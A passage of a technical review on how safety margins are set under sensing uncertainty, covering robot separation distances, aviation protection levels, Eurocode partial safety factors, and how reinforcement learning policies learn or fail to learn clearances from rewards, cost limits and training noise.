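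S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops, S_r how far the robot moves before it reacts, and S_s how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor registers it. The last two terms account for sensing error. Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's.

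The 2025 edition of the main robot safety standard has replaced the specification. ISO 10218-2 incorporates most of the specification's requirements and puts the separation distance in Annex L, which is normative, so compliant installations must follow it (ISO, 2025). Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the original formulas moved to that annex.

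*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives realistic numbers for a small robot arm. The person's hand approaches at up to 0.8 metres a second and the arm moves at up to 0.3. The arm takes 0.08 seconds to react and another 0.15 to stop. In that time the hand can move 18 cm. The arm can move 2 cm before it starts braking and about 2 cm more while braking, if it slows evenly. The paper allows 8 cm for C and 2 cm for each of the two position errors, so the total is about 35 cm, of which only 4 cm is for sensing error.

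The distance grows by one centimetre for each centimetre of sensing error. Adding the two 2 cm errors gives 4 cm, which is more cautious than the structural method, which would combine independent errors as √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 cm. But the formula contains no target reliability. The protection a Z_d of 2 cm gives depends on how often the real error exceeds 2 cm, and someone has to decide separately how often is acceptable.

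This becomes a problem when a neural network locates the person. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, compared four such methods with a marker-based motion capture system. Within 4 metres of the camera, depth errors were below 10 cm for methods that detect the whole body and within about 15 cm for those that identify separate body parts. At 6 metres, the depth error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. Bricher and Müller therefore based Z_d on measurements closer than 6 metres, and concluded that a person further than that from the camera should never be within 1.5 metres of the robot.

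The paper's error bounds add one standard deviation to the average offset. If the errors were normally distributed, about one reading in six would exceed such a bound, a much smaller margin than the three or four standard deviations of a structural code. The paper presents the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety device. It also reports poses in which one of the methods did not detect the person at all, and no value of Z_d covers a missed detection.

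Worst-case assumptions in the other terms of the distance can greatly reduce how much work a robot gets done. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a robot arm doing pick-and-place work for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. Under the standard speed rule, which treats the person as approaching at a constant speed, the arm ran at 15 percent of its planned speed on average and finished 41 rounds. With a controller that also used the person's measured acceleration and predicted the smallest distance that would occur during a stop, it finished 994. Better information explains only part of the gain, because the second controller could also move the arm off its path, and often did.

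Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest saving time in another way, by keeping a smaller distance from other machines than from people. A collision with a delivery cart costs only money, so the best margin is smaller even if the sensing error is the same.

### Protection levels in satellite navigation

Aviation systems that correct satellite-based position estimates, such as the Wide Area Augmentation System in the United States, use the estimated error to determine whether an approach may go ahead. They do this because an aircraft on final approach cannot compensate for a poor position estimate by staying further from the runway.

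The receiver on board continuously calculates a protection level, a distance from the estimated position that should almost certainly contain the true one. For height during a precision approach, the formula is

VPL = 5.33 × σ_V

where VPL is the vertical protection level and σ_V is the standard deviation of the height error. The receiver works out σ_V from the positions of the satellites in the sky and from error sizes that the ground network broadcasts for each satellite and for the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere that delays the signals. With normal errors, the height would be wrong by more than 5.33σ about once in ten million times.

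Each type of approach has an alert limit, which the protection level must not exceed. The limit is 50 metres for approaches that let the pilot descend to about 250 feet before seeing the runway, and 35 metres for those that go down to 200 feet. If σ_V is 5 metres, the protection level is 27 metres and both approaches are available. If σ_V is 7 metres, the protection level is 37 metres, which rules out the lower approach. If σ_V is above about 9.4 metres, neither is available, and the pilot has to use another procedure or airport.

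The limit stays fixed, while the protection level rises as the signal gets worse. Once the protection level exceeds the limit, the operation is refused, just as the tabletop robot should decline the job once its sensor is bad enough. Real errors have more extreme values than a normal curve predicts, so the ground network broadcasts a σ large enough for the normal curve to cover them. These precautions can interrupt service even when the actual position errors are small. A strong solar storm, for example, can close precision approaches over a whole region for hours.

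### Uneven reliability in the Eurocodes

The procedure for calibrating a building code is clear, but few of the safety factors in use came from it. According to Nadolski and colleagues, partial factors in past standards often came from expert judgement or from matching older design methods, and it is unclear whether they were based on any consistent probabilistic reasoning. Current standards in Europe and North America combine experience with simple statistics. Sørensen wrote in 2002 that judgement had been the main method until ten or twenty years earlier.

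Even a formal calibration may take its target from past practice. Köhler reports that in an exercise for the revision of the Eurocodes, the target was the average reliability that the existing factors produced. This kind of calibration can make reliability more even, but it can't show whether the average was right.

*Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) reports the reliability index β for 810 design cases, covering nine combinations of material and failure type under wind, snow and the loads from using a building. The new code offers three ways of combining loads, and each country chooses one. The simplest applies the full factors to permanent and variable loads together, and gives an average β of 3.74 over 50 years, just under the target of 3.8. The other two reduce or drop some loads in each check, and give averages of 3.51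 and 3.48. At a β of 3.48, the calculated chance of failure is about 3.5 times what it would be at the target.

The spread is more striking. Under the simplest option, β runs from 2.4 to 4.5 depending on the material and the loads. That is the difference between 1 failure in about 120 and 1 in about 290,000 over 50 years, for structures that all satisfy the same code. Much of it arises because one factor of 1.5 covers every variable load, though snow and wind are harder to predict than the loads inside a building. Köhler and colleagues refitted the factors with a separate one for each type of load:

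| Load | Existing factor | Refitted factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Use of the building | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |

The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, recommend smaller changes in the same direction: a lower factor for the self-weight of materials that vary little, and slightly higher factors for wind and snow. Some older national codes already made similar adjustments. Nadolski and colleagues note that Hungary's former standard raised its snow factor from 1.40 to 1.75 depending on snow's share of the total load.

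It is less certain that European buildings fall short of the target. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, found that the official wind and snow maps of several countries overstate the loads. If the calculation accounts for this, the designs meet the recommended targets, and raising the factors would waste material. Köhler and colleagues warn that their averages depend on the assumed distributions, and they consider the unevenness a more reliable finding. They also point out that about twenty years of use have brought no reports of higher failure rates, but this is weak evidence because a rise from 7 to 25 failures per 100,000 structures over 50 years would be very hard to notice.

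A second generation of Eurocodes is replacing the first, which ends on 30 March 2028. The responsible European committee, CEN/TC 250, set deadlines of 30 March 2026 for distributing the final texts to national standards bodies and 30 September 2027 for publication. Ireland's standards body, NSAI (2026), plans to adopt the whole set together by the end of March 2027. The codes are still being revised, and in August 2026 the German body, DIN (2026), published a draft of a second amendment to the part that contains the basic safety rules. The European Commission's *Second generation of the Eurocodes* lists changes that include rules for assessing and reusing existing structures and stronger requirements for robustness, meaning that local damage should not bring down the whole building.

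The new code for concrete also lets the margin shrink when engineers know more. Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors*, examine its Annex A, which extends an earlier provision and calculates a strength factor as

γ = e^(α·β·V) / μ

where μ is the average real strength divided by the value used in design. For shear in concrete without shear reinforcement, V is 0.137 and μ is 1.085, which gives the standard factor of 1.40. If better quality control and measurements on site brought V down to 0.10, with μ unchanged, the factor would fall to 1.25.

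Such a rule gives engineers a reason to measure, but its accuracy depends on its approximations. Feiri and colleagues tested it on a hypothetical strength made up of three normally distributed quantities. The formula in Annex A gave a β of 4.29, while a detailed simulation gave 3.57, which means a chance of failure twenty times as high. In a second example with less variable quantities, the formula gave 4.98 and the simulation 4.56. The formula overstated the design's safety in both cases, and the error was larger where the uncertainty was greater.

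### Dangers without a probability

Nadolski and colleagues stress that the target reliabilities in codes do not account for human error, so β is a notional figure that is useful for comparing designs but does not predict how many will collapse. When the European codes were coming in, the engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argued that adjusting partial factors mainly affects economy and everyday performance, and that a gross error in design or construction is the greatest risk to the public.

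Some engineers still want to replace safety factors with direct calculation of the probability of failure. Hansson replies that safety factors cover hazards that such calculations can't. By standard accounts they guard against five things: higher loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, imperfect theories of how a part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Only the loads and materials have useful statistics, and even those include little data on extreme values. Tests on a material often can't distinguish between two plausible distributions that nearly agree around the average but differ greatly at the extremes. In the example worked above, switching from a normal to a lognormal distribution with the same mean and spread lowered the safety factor from 1.71 to 1.32.

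No such statistics exist for theoretical mistakes and unknown mechanisms, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship, and an analysis showing that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He advises fitting them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and leaving them out would then be disastrous. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, treat the two approaches as complementary, with probabilities most useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures.

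The argument is a persuasive reason to keep some reserve beyond what the known distributions require, but it doesn't establish how much. Extra strength also doesn't help against every surprise. A beam 50 percent stronger than necessary will probably survive an underestimated load, but it will still fall if the builder forgets the bolts at its support. Engineers rely on separate measures for errors of that kind. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, observes that engineers still add robust design and quality assurance in practice, although the probabilistic method should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty.

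In the current recalibration, Formichi and colleagues want to count the hidden reserve in the wind and snow maps towards the target, which would save material. By Hansson's argument, some of that reserve may be compensating for errors that no probability model includes, and nobody can say how much. A committee that compares only calculated figures will tend to cut the reserve too much, because it will count the easily calculated saving but leave out the lost protection, which is hard to calculate.

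A robot whose camera fails to detect a person presents the same difficulty. Z_d describes how far off a detection may be, so enlarging it does nothing when there is no detection. An independent barrier can help. In Parma and colleagues' laboratory, a radar sensor checks the person's position as reported by the camera.

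## What reward alone teaches about keeping a distance

Engineers who write a design code set its safety factors, but a designer who uses reinforcement learning usually chooses only the reward. A common reward subtracts a small amount for every step and penalizes collisions. Under this reward, a policy gains nothing by keeping extra distance from an obstacle whose exact position is known.

Suppose the tabletop robot measures its distance from the edge perfectly and stops exactly where it plans to. The best margin is then zero. Each extra centimetre leaves more of the table dirty, and the robot receives no penalty whether it stops a millimetre or ten centimetres from the edge. A larger penalty for falling wouldn't change the best margin, since the robot already avoids falling.

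A larger margin prevents some falls when there is sensing error, so a collision penalty can teach a policy to keep one, but only against whatever was unpredictable in training.

### A robot arm that passes too close

The simulated arm that Hao trained to reach past two pillars fits this account. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm throughout training and drifted at random by up to 15 mm around fixed positions. At each step the arm lost 0.05 points plus one point for each metre left to the goal. It lost another 0.2 points if it was inside a pillar, which it could pass through. Its clearance averaged 9.6 mm over 30 training runs rather than zero, probably because the pillars drifted and the learning algorithm tried random actions during training.

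Hao then added a penalty for coming within 80 mm of a pillar. For a clearance of d millimetres, each step costs

1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²

This penalty decreases with distance outside the pillar, so backing away now increases the reward. It also fades towards the 80 mm boundary, while each increase in path length lowers the reward further, and the arm settled at 47.9 mm. The table shows the results after Hao widened the pillars once training was over. Success means reaching the goal without touching a pillar, and a negative clearance means that the average path cut into one.

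| Pillar radius | Clearance, collision penalty only | Success | Clearance, with proximity penalty | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (training) | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 47.9 mm | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 4.6 mm | 69.3% | 42.9 mm | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | −0.4 mm | 32.9% | 37.9 mm | 94.3% |
| 45 mm | −5.4 mm | 22.8% | 32.9 mm | 94.3% |
| 50 mm | −10.4 mm | 17.2% | 27.9 mm | 93.5% |
| 55 mm | −15.4 mm | 9.5% | 22.9 mm | 89.4% |

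The two success rates do not differ significantly at the training radius, so a test there would not have revealed the difference in clearance. Neither policy can observe the radius, so neither adapts to it.

Raising the collision penalty did much less. Hao retrained the arm without the proximity penalty and raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5, and then to 10. At 5, the clearance was 9.9 mm and success with the widest pillars was 8.8 percent. At 10, the clearance rose to 17.3 mm and success to 18.0 percent, but only two of ten training runs stayed above 50 percent, while all 30 runs with the proximity penalty did. With the proximity penalty, a step inside a pillar loses only 1.7 points, far less than 5 or 10, so the difference comes from the penalty's slope outside the pillar rather than the size of the penalty for contact. The 17.3 mm clearance is also close to the 15 mm by which the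 pillars drifted, as one would expect if a larger collision penalty protects only against the variation in training.

Observing the pillars did not help the policy by itself. Hao retrained it with the pillars' positions and its own clearance among its inputs, but without the proximity penalty it still collided in 13.5 percent of episodes at the training radius and 83.1 percent at 55 mm. Hao suggests, but did not test, that a collision penalty of 0.2 was too low to make a detour worthwhile.

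A conventional planner, which reads the positions and the radius at every step and applies a fixed formula to push the arm away from nearby pillars, did adapt. It kept a distance of about 49 mm at every radius, never collided and reached 90 percent of the goals, but its paths were more than twice as long as those of the learned policy with the proximity penalty.

The learned margin also had drawbacks. The arm took a path about 19 percent longer and failed to reach 5.7 percent of the goals at the training radius. The designer effectively sets the size of this margin through the penalty. Widening the penalised zone from 40 to 100 mm raised the clearance from 25 to 57 mm. Doubling the weight of the penalty raised the clearance to 68 mm, but three of ten runs then failed to learn to reach the goal.

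The experiment covers one simulated task, in which collisions have unusually mild consequences. Hao let the arm pass through pillars because, in early runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy without the proximity penalty collided every time. Hao also kept the radius fixed in training. If it had varied, a collision penalty alone would have favoured keeping a greater distance, as the tabletop robot does when it cannot detect whether its lens is dirty.

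### Margins that come from random actions

The agent's own actions are another source of unpredictability. While learning, an agent has to try actions that do not look best, or it would never discover better ones. Only some algorithms account for the risks of this exploration.

Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms, differ in exactly this way. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

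Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

SARSA: r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among all possible next actions, while SARSA uses the estimate for the action a′ that the agent takes next, even if that action is chosen at random.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare the two in their textbook's cliff-walking example. An agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and the ten squares between the corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every move and 100 for stepping onto a cliff square, which also sends it back to the start. It picks a direction at random on 10 percent of its moves.

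A quarter of those random moves go down, so each step along the edge carries a 2.5 percent risk of a fall, and the agent falls in more than one crossing in five. Walking one row higher takes two extra moves and cuts the risk per crossing to below 1 percent, provided the agent steps back up after a slip. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learns the path along the edge, because its target is calculated as if the agent will never slip again. That path is best for an agent that takes no random steps, but it earns less reward than SARSA's during training because the agent keeps falling.

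*On-Policy Learning*, a textbook chapter, gives the more physical example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. The best route may pass close to the stairs, yet be dangerous while the robot is exploring.

SARSA keeps its margin only if some of its moves stay random throughout training. If the share of random moves shrinks to zero during training, both algorithms learn the path along the edge. By the rough count above, that path becomes the better route at some share below 1 percent. If exploration stops only when training ends, the SARSA agent keeps its detour because its estimates are no longer updated. The detour then wastes moves in this grid, but on a real staircase it might protect against a slippery floor.

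In both cases, the margin matches how erratically the agent acted in training and is unrelated to sensing error. A robot that explored erratically with a clean camera may keep a generous distance, but its training gave it no incentive to increase that distance when the camera gets dirty. Sensor noise during training is a separate source of randomness with its own effects.

### Choosing the most overestimated action

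Q-learning's maximum can also remove a margin worth keeping. Suppose a delivery robot can pass a pillar at a wide distance, which always earns 10 points, or pass close to it, which earns 12. Two percent of close passes end in a crash, which subtracts 200 points. A close pass therefore earns 12 − 0.02 × 200 = 8 points on average, so the wide pass is better.

After 20 close passes, there is a 67 percent chance that the robot has not crashed. In that case, it estimates the value of a close pass at 12 and chooses to pass close. If it has crashed, its estimate is 2 or lower, and it chooses the wide path. The estimate for a close pass averages 8, which is correct. But the larger of the close and wide estimates averages 11.3, although neither option is worth more than 10.

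*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that any source of error in the value estimates can cause this overestimation, and reports substantial overestimates in some Atari games. Overestimation matters for safety margins because values near a danger depend on rare accidents, which makes them harder to estimate than values further away. Q-learning also passes the inflated value back to earlier states, so routes that lead to the narrow gap become overvalued too. An agent that keeps taking the gap will correct its estimate only after it eventually crashes.

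The standard correction is double Q-learning, which *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to van Hasselt in 2010. It learns two sets of estimates from separate experience, using one to choose the action and the other to value it. In the example, the estimate for the close pass from a second set of 20 passes is 8 on average. The algorithm then propagates back a value of 0.67 × 8 + 0.33 × 10, or about 8.7, which is the true value of the robot's choice. This removes the inflated value but adds no caution, and the robot still passes close two times in three until it has more data.

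*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that in practice Double DQN, a version of double Q-learning for neural networks, only partly removes the inflation. Clipped double Q-learning, another variant, which Murphy covers in *Reinforcement Learning*, trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates, which favours caution wherever they disagree. But it cannot produce a margin that the reward does not encourage. Hao repeated the pillar experiment with SAC and TD3, two algorithms that use this technique, and without the proximity penalty they left clearances of only about 8 mm.

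Some methods estimate the cost of accidents separately from the reward. Their bias is in the opposite direction, towards underestimation, because a policy that minimises a noisy estimate of cost favours actions whose estimates are too low. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared one method's estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes, and found severe underestimation and frequent breaches of the cost limit. To correct this, it replaces the estimate with an upper confidence bound, which the true cost is unlikely to exceed. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes most of the breaches during training to underestimation, and *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports the same bias in methods that learn from experience gathered by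 earlier policies.

### Policies that use up their safety budget

A limit on cost looks like a way to guarantee a margin. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer counts harmful events as a cost, sets a limit d, and looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward and J_c the expected total cost. But if breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best policy uses the whole allowance. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, proved this with a simple argument. Take a limit of 5, a cautious policy with a cost of 2 and a reward of 100, and a bold policy with a cost of 20 and a reward of 160. An agent that follows the bold policy in one run out of six, chosen at random, and the cautious policy otherwise has an average cost of exactly 5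 and a reward of 110. The same trick improves any policy that stays below the limit, so no such policy can be the best.

In practice, training often settles on a policy whose cost is below the limit, and some researchers treat that as a defect. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that raises a policy's cost when it is below the limit and lowers it when it is above. On one simulated navigation task, the algorithm earned more reward than two existing methods, which had settled well below the limit.

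More common methods also push the policy towards the limit. They subtract the cost from the reward with a weight that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) explain in *CSPO* that the weight reacts late, so the policy tends to swing back and forth across the limit. Their method adds a correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit. This correction returns the policy to safety faster but doesn't change which policy is best.

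Using the full allowance isn't reckless in itself, since the designer declared it acceptable. A tabletop robot that uses its full limit of 0.027 percent on falls, with a sensing error of σ = 1 cm, still keeps a margin of 3.5 cm from the edge. But it has no unused allowance to absorb an increase in sensing error. If σ doubles and the robot keeps the same distance, it falls on about 4.2 percent of stops, more than 150 times the limit.

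Liu and colleagues tested trained policies by adding small random errors to all of the policies' observations. The simulated robots' task was either to run as fast as they could between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit, or to run in a circle while staying inside a zone narrower than the circle. The cost was the number of violations per episode, with a limit of 5.

| Task | Cost without noise | Cost with random noise |
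|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.2 | 16.7 |
| Drone, run | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Ant, run | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 29.6 |
| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 14.3 |
| Ant, circle | 4.5 | 4.9 |

Noise pushed the cost over the limit in four of the six tasks. In three of those four, the cost had been well below the limit before noise was added, so running close to the limit can't fully explain the violations. The flat penalty is a likelier explanation, because a car just under the speed limit has zero cost, like one well under it, but earns more reward. The noise may also have made the robots steer badly, and we can't separate that effect from the effect of a thin margin using these figures.

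Errors chosen to do harm were far worse. In the car's running task, Liu and colleagues picked the errors that would raise the reward most, within the same size limit. The reward rose from 561 to 625 and the cost from 0.2 to 184, so anyone who monitored only the reward would have seen an improvement.

A designer can set the limit below what is really acceptable, or limit the average cost over the worst cases instead of over all cases. Hao also proposes making the cost depend on clearance, so that the limit would apply to how close the arm comes to obstacles as well as how often it collides. This proposal is still untested on the arm.

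## What happens when sensors are noisy during training

A policy trained with a collision penalty learns to allow for whatever was unpredictable in training, so adding sensor noise during training seems an obvious way to make it keep a safety margin. For this to work, failures must happen often enough for the policy to learn from them, and must be penalized heavily enough to outweigh the time lost to caution. For the margin to also change with the noise, the policy must be able to estimate how noisy its sensors currently are, either from a signal or from its memory of past observations.

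Rare failures are easy to miss, as with the delivery robot that had not yet crashed into its pillar. With σ = 1 cm and a margin of 3.0 cm, the tabletop robot has a 26 percent chance of never falling in 1,000 stops. If it doesn't fall, that margin appears to perform better than the best margin, 3.5 cm.

### A driving policy that cannot see every car

*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze et al., 2025) compares policies that receive a signal of sensing quality with policies that don't. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car had to cover 150 metres of straight road behind two cars that kept braking. The policy controlled only the accelerator and brake. It received a coarse overhead map of the road showing nearby vehicles, plus its own speed and a few similar readings. It had no memory of earlier maps.

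To imitate faulty perception, the researchers deleted vehicles from the map: the nearest car ahead, both cars ahead, the car behind, or all of them. In the mixed condition, the simulator picked one of these faults or a correct view at random and kept it for 50 to 400 time steps before picking again.

The car earned 5 points per metre of progress at the start of a run, and this rate fell steadily to 3 points at the time limit of 7,500 steps. It earned 100 points for finishing and lost 50 for colliding, running out of time or failing to set off, any of which ended the run. A car that crashed after 50 metres also gave up at least 300 points for the remaining distance and the 100 for finishing, so it lost much more than the 50-point penalty.

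Grabowsky and colleagues trained one policy on correct views, one on mixed faults, and one on mixed faults with a signal identifying the current fault. They tested each policy in 60 runs per condition. The gap in the table is the average distance to the car ahead.

| | Trained on correct views | Trained on faults | Trained on faults with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished, correct view | 85% | 70% | 60% |
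| Runs finished, mixed faults | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Steps spent braking, correct view | 57% | 62% | 57% |
| Steps spent braking, mixed faults | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Gap, correct view | 23.0 m | 29.2 m | 24.4 m |
| Gap, nearest car missing | 24.9 m | 31.7 m | 30.5 m |
| Gap, both cars ahead missing | 24.8 m | 32.4 m | 28.7 m |
| Gap, all vehicles missing | 24.9 m | 109.9 m | 77.6 m |
| Gap, mixed faults | 22.7 m | 38.4 m | 29.4 m |

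The policy trained on correct views drove into the car ahead whenever that car was missing from its map, typically after about 44 metres. Its gap of about 25 metres in those tests is only its average distance from that car before the crash.

Training on faults made the car more cautious in general. Without a signal, it kept 29 metres from the car ahead even when its view was correct. The informed policy, which received the signal, kept 24 metres when the signal reported a correct view and 30 metres when the nearest car was missing. Its gap changed by 6 metres, compared with 2.6 metres without the signal. In one plotted mixed run, it also came within 10 to 15 metres of the car ahead when only the car behind was missing, which is sensible because that fault doesn't affect the gap ahead.

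Even without the signal, the car hung back by 110 metres when every vehicle disappeared from the map. Every run began with two cars ahead, so an empty map was probably a recognisable sign of trouble in itself.

But the informed policy finished only a third of its mixed runs, so it adapted to the faults without becoming safe enough. It took about 2,500 steps per run and covered 116 metres on average, while the uninformed policy took about 3,800 steps and covered 133 metres. When the nearest car was missing for a whole run, the informed policy never finished, and the uninformed policy finished 3 percent of the time.

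The informed policy also earned 16 percent less reward under mixed faults. An informed policy can ignore the signal and drive exactly like the uninformed one, so the best informed policy would earn at least as much. Training had evidently not found the best use of the signal after two million steps. Luck may also explain some of the difference, because the comparison uses one selected policy for each kind of training. The signal was perfect, whereas a real perception system would have to estimate when it was missing a car.

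### When noise teaches a robot to take risks

Training with noise had the opposite effect in a maze. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) simulated a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal in a cluttered area 10 metres square. The robot received 20 distance readings from a lidar, which measures range with laser light, and always received the true distance and direction of the goal. In each run, the simulator added errors of up to about 5 metres to every lidar reading taken inside a randomly placed square zone.

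The researchers used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one policy without noise and another with zones 3 metres wide. The table shows how 100 runs of each policy ended.

| Training | Test | Reached goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No noise | 7 m noisy zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 m noisy zone | No noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 3 m noisy zone | 7 m noisy zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

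In the larger noisy zone, the policy trained without noise often stopped moving until time ran out. The policy trained with noise kept moving, so it had nearly twice as many successes and more than twice as many crashes as the other policy.

The reward favours driving on. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, a crash lost 1, and each step lost 1/50, with a limit of 50 steps. Standing still for a whole run therefore lost 1 point, the same as a crash. Suppose that driving on takes 25 steps and reaches the goal with probability p. It earns

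p − (1 − p) − 0.5

on average, which is better than −1 whenever p is above 25 percent. If a crash had cost 10 points, the robot would have needed an 86 percent chance of success before driving on was worthwhile. By the same reasoning, the more cautious results in the table would have earned the higher total if a crash had cost more than about 2.7 points, leaving aside the step costs of runs that ended early.

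Grabowsky and colleagues also penalised a crash and a timeout equally, yet their policies became more careful. Their car had time to be careful and still finish, since a run with a correct view took about 3,200 of the 7,500 steps allowed. The maze robot had little time to spare. Its noisy zone also did not move, so waiting did not improve its view.

The size of the noise probably mattered as well. The tabletop robot's best margin shrinks to zero once σ is large enough, and errors of several metres in a 10-metre maze leave no room for a useful margin. A robot that can't tell where the walls are must either stop or keep moving without knowing what it might hit. Wisniewski and colleagues tested the extreme case with a camera whose image went black inside the zone. On a map without obstacles, the policy trained without blackouts stopped when the image went black and reached the goal 5 times in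 100. The policy trained with blackouts drove in circles until it happened to reach the goal, which it did 75 times in 100.

Wisniewski and colleagues suggest that the policy trained without noise stopped because the noisy readings were unlike anything in its training, and that it had not been taught to stop in response to them. Its stopping should therefore not be credited to good judgement.

Risk-taking also doesn't explain all of the crashes. The policy trained with noise crashed more often even with accurate readings, when there was no reason to take risks, so the noise may have made it harder to learn to avoid walls. TD3, another algorithm, did worse on every test map after training with noise. Its success rate on the map without noise fell from 87 to 70 percent.

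### Averaging readings and paying for new ones

A policy needs little extra distance from obstacles if it can average out the sensor noise. *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (Meijer, Pantic and colleagues, 2024) combined a neural network that suggests a direction with a hand-designed layer that pushes the robot away from obstacles. The network learned from the shortest routes to the goal in simulated worlds. A later test in scanned indoor rooms added random errors to the distance readings, with a standard deviation (σ) set as a percentage of the measured distance.

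| σ, as a share of distance | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 33% |
| Path length | 4.80 m | 4.81 m | 4.80 m | 4.80 m | 5.12 m |

Path length stayed constant with noise of up to 30 percent, which suggests that the system didn't increase its safety margin, since a robot that keeps farther from obstacles normally takes a longer path. It may not have needed a larger margin, because each reading had its own independent error and many readings were of the same wall. Averaging 100 of them would cut a 30 percent error to 3 percent. The errors were also proportional to distance, so they were smallest for the nearest obstacles. At half a metre, a 30 percent error is only 15 cm. Errors shared by many readings, such as those caused by a dirty lens, would be a harder test.

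A version with memory gave almost the same results at noise levels up to 30 percent and succeeded 40 percent of the time at the highest noise level. The slightly longer paths there could reflect more distance from obstacles or more wandering.

A robot can also respond to noise by taking another reading. *When to Localize?* (Shek, Torshizi and colleagues, 2024) studied a simulated underwater robot that drifts off course and can surface to find its position. At each step on a grid, its policy chooses between moving and taking a position fix, which loses it 1 point. Each move goes straight ahead 80 percent of the time and drifts to one side otherwise. A program called a particle filter keeps 100 guesses of the robot's position and moves each one with random drift. The policy receives the share of guesses that have hit an obstacle, along with the estimated distance to the goal. That share is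 a direct measure of how dangerous the robot's uncertainty is, which Grabowsky's and Wisniewski's policies lacked.

Shek and colleagues trained this policy, RiskRL, under a limit of 40 percent on the chance of failure. When they increased the drift, the policy took more fixes and stayed within the limit in its training environment. When they made the fixes less accurate, it took about as many as before and succeeded about as often. A bad fix was at most one square off, whereas drift builds up between fixes, so this noise probably did little harm. It is also unclear whether the policy should take more fixes or fewer when they are less accurate, since they leave more uncertainty but each one is less useful.

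The same researchers trained an ordinary reinforcement learning policy with a penalty of 256 points for a failure. In two new environments, it averaged only 4.8 and 2.6 fixes per run. RiskRL took slightly more fixes than a rule that takes one after every three moves, and it succeeded in 57 and 61 percent of runs, while no other method exceeded 31 percent. RiskRL's failure rate in the first environment was 43 percent, just over the limit.

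The ordinary policy's training discounted future rewards by 5 percent per step, so the penalty of 256 for a failure 50 steps ahead counted for only about 20 points. The two policies also differed in network size and discount rate, so the limit on failures may not account for the whole gap.

### What memory adds

The tabletop robot had to keep the same margin for a clean lens and a dirty one because it couldn't tell them apart. If it could remember its recent readings, it could estimate σ from their scatter. Ten readings of a fixed distance typically give σ to within about a quarter of its true value, which is easily enough to tell a σ of 1 cm from one of 4 cm.

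In principle, training alone can teach a policy to do this, provided that the simulator draws a new σ for each run without revealing it and the policy has a memory that lasts through the run. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) explains why. Averaging the loss over many training runs with different hidden conditions approximates the expected loss over all possible conditions. The strategy with the lowest expected loss is the Bayes-optimal one, which updates its beliefs about the hidden conditions by Bayes' rule and chooses the best actions given those beliefs. A network that minimises the loss must therefore behave as if it were updating a belief.

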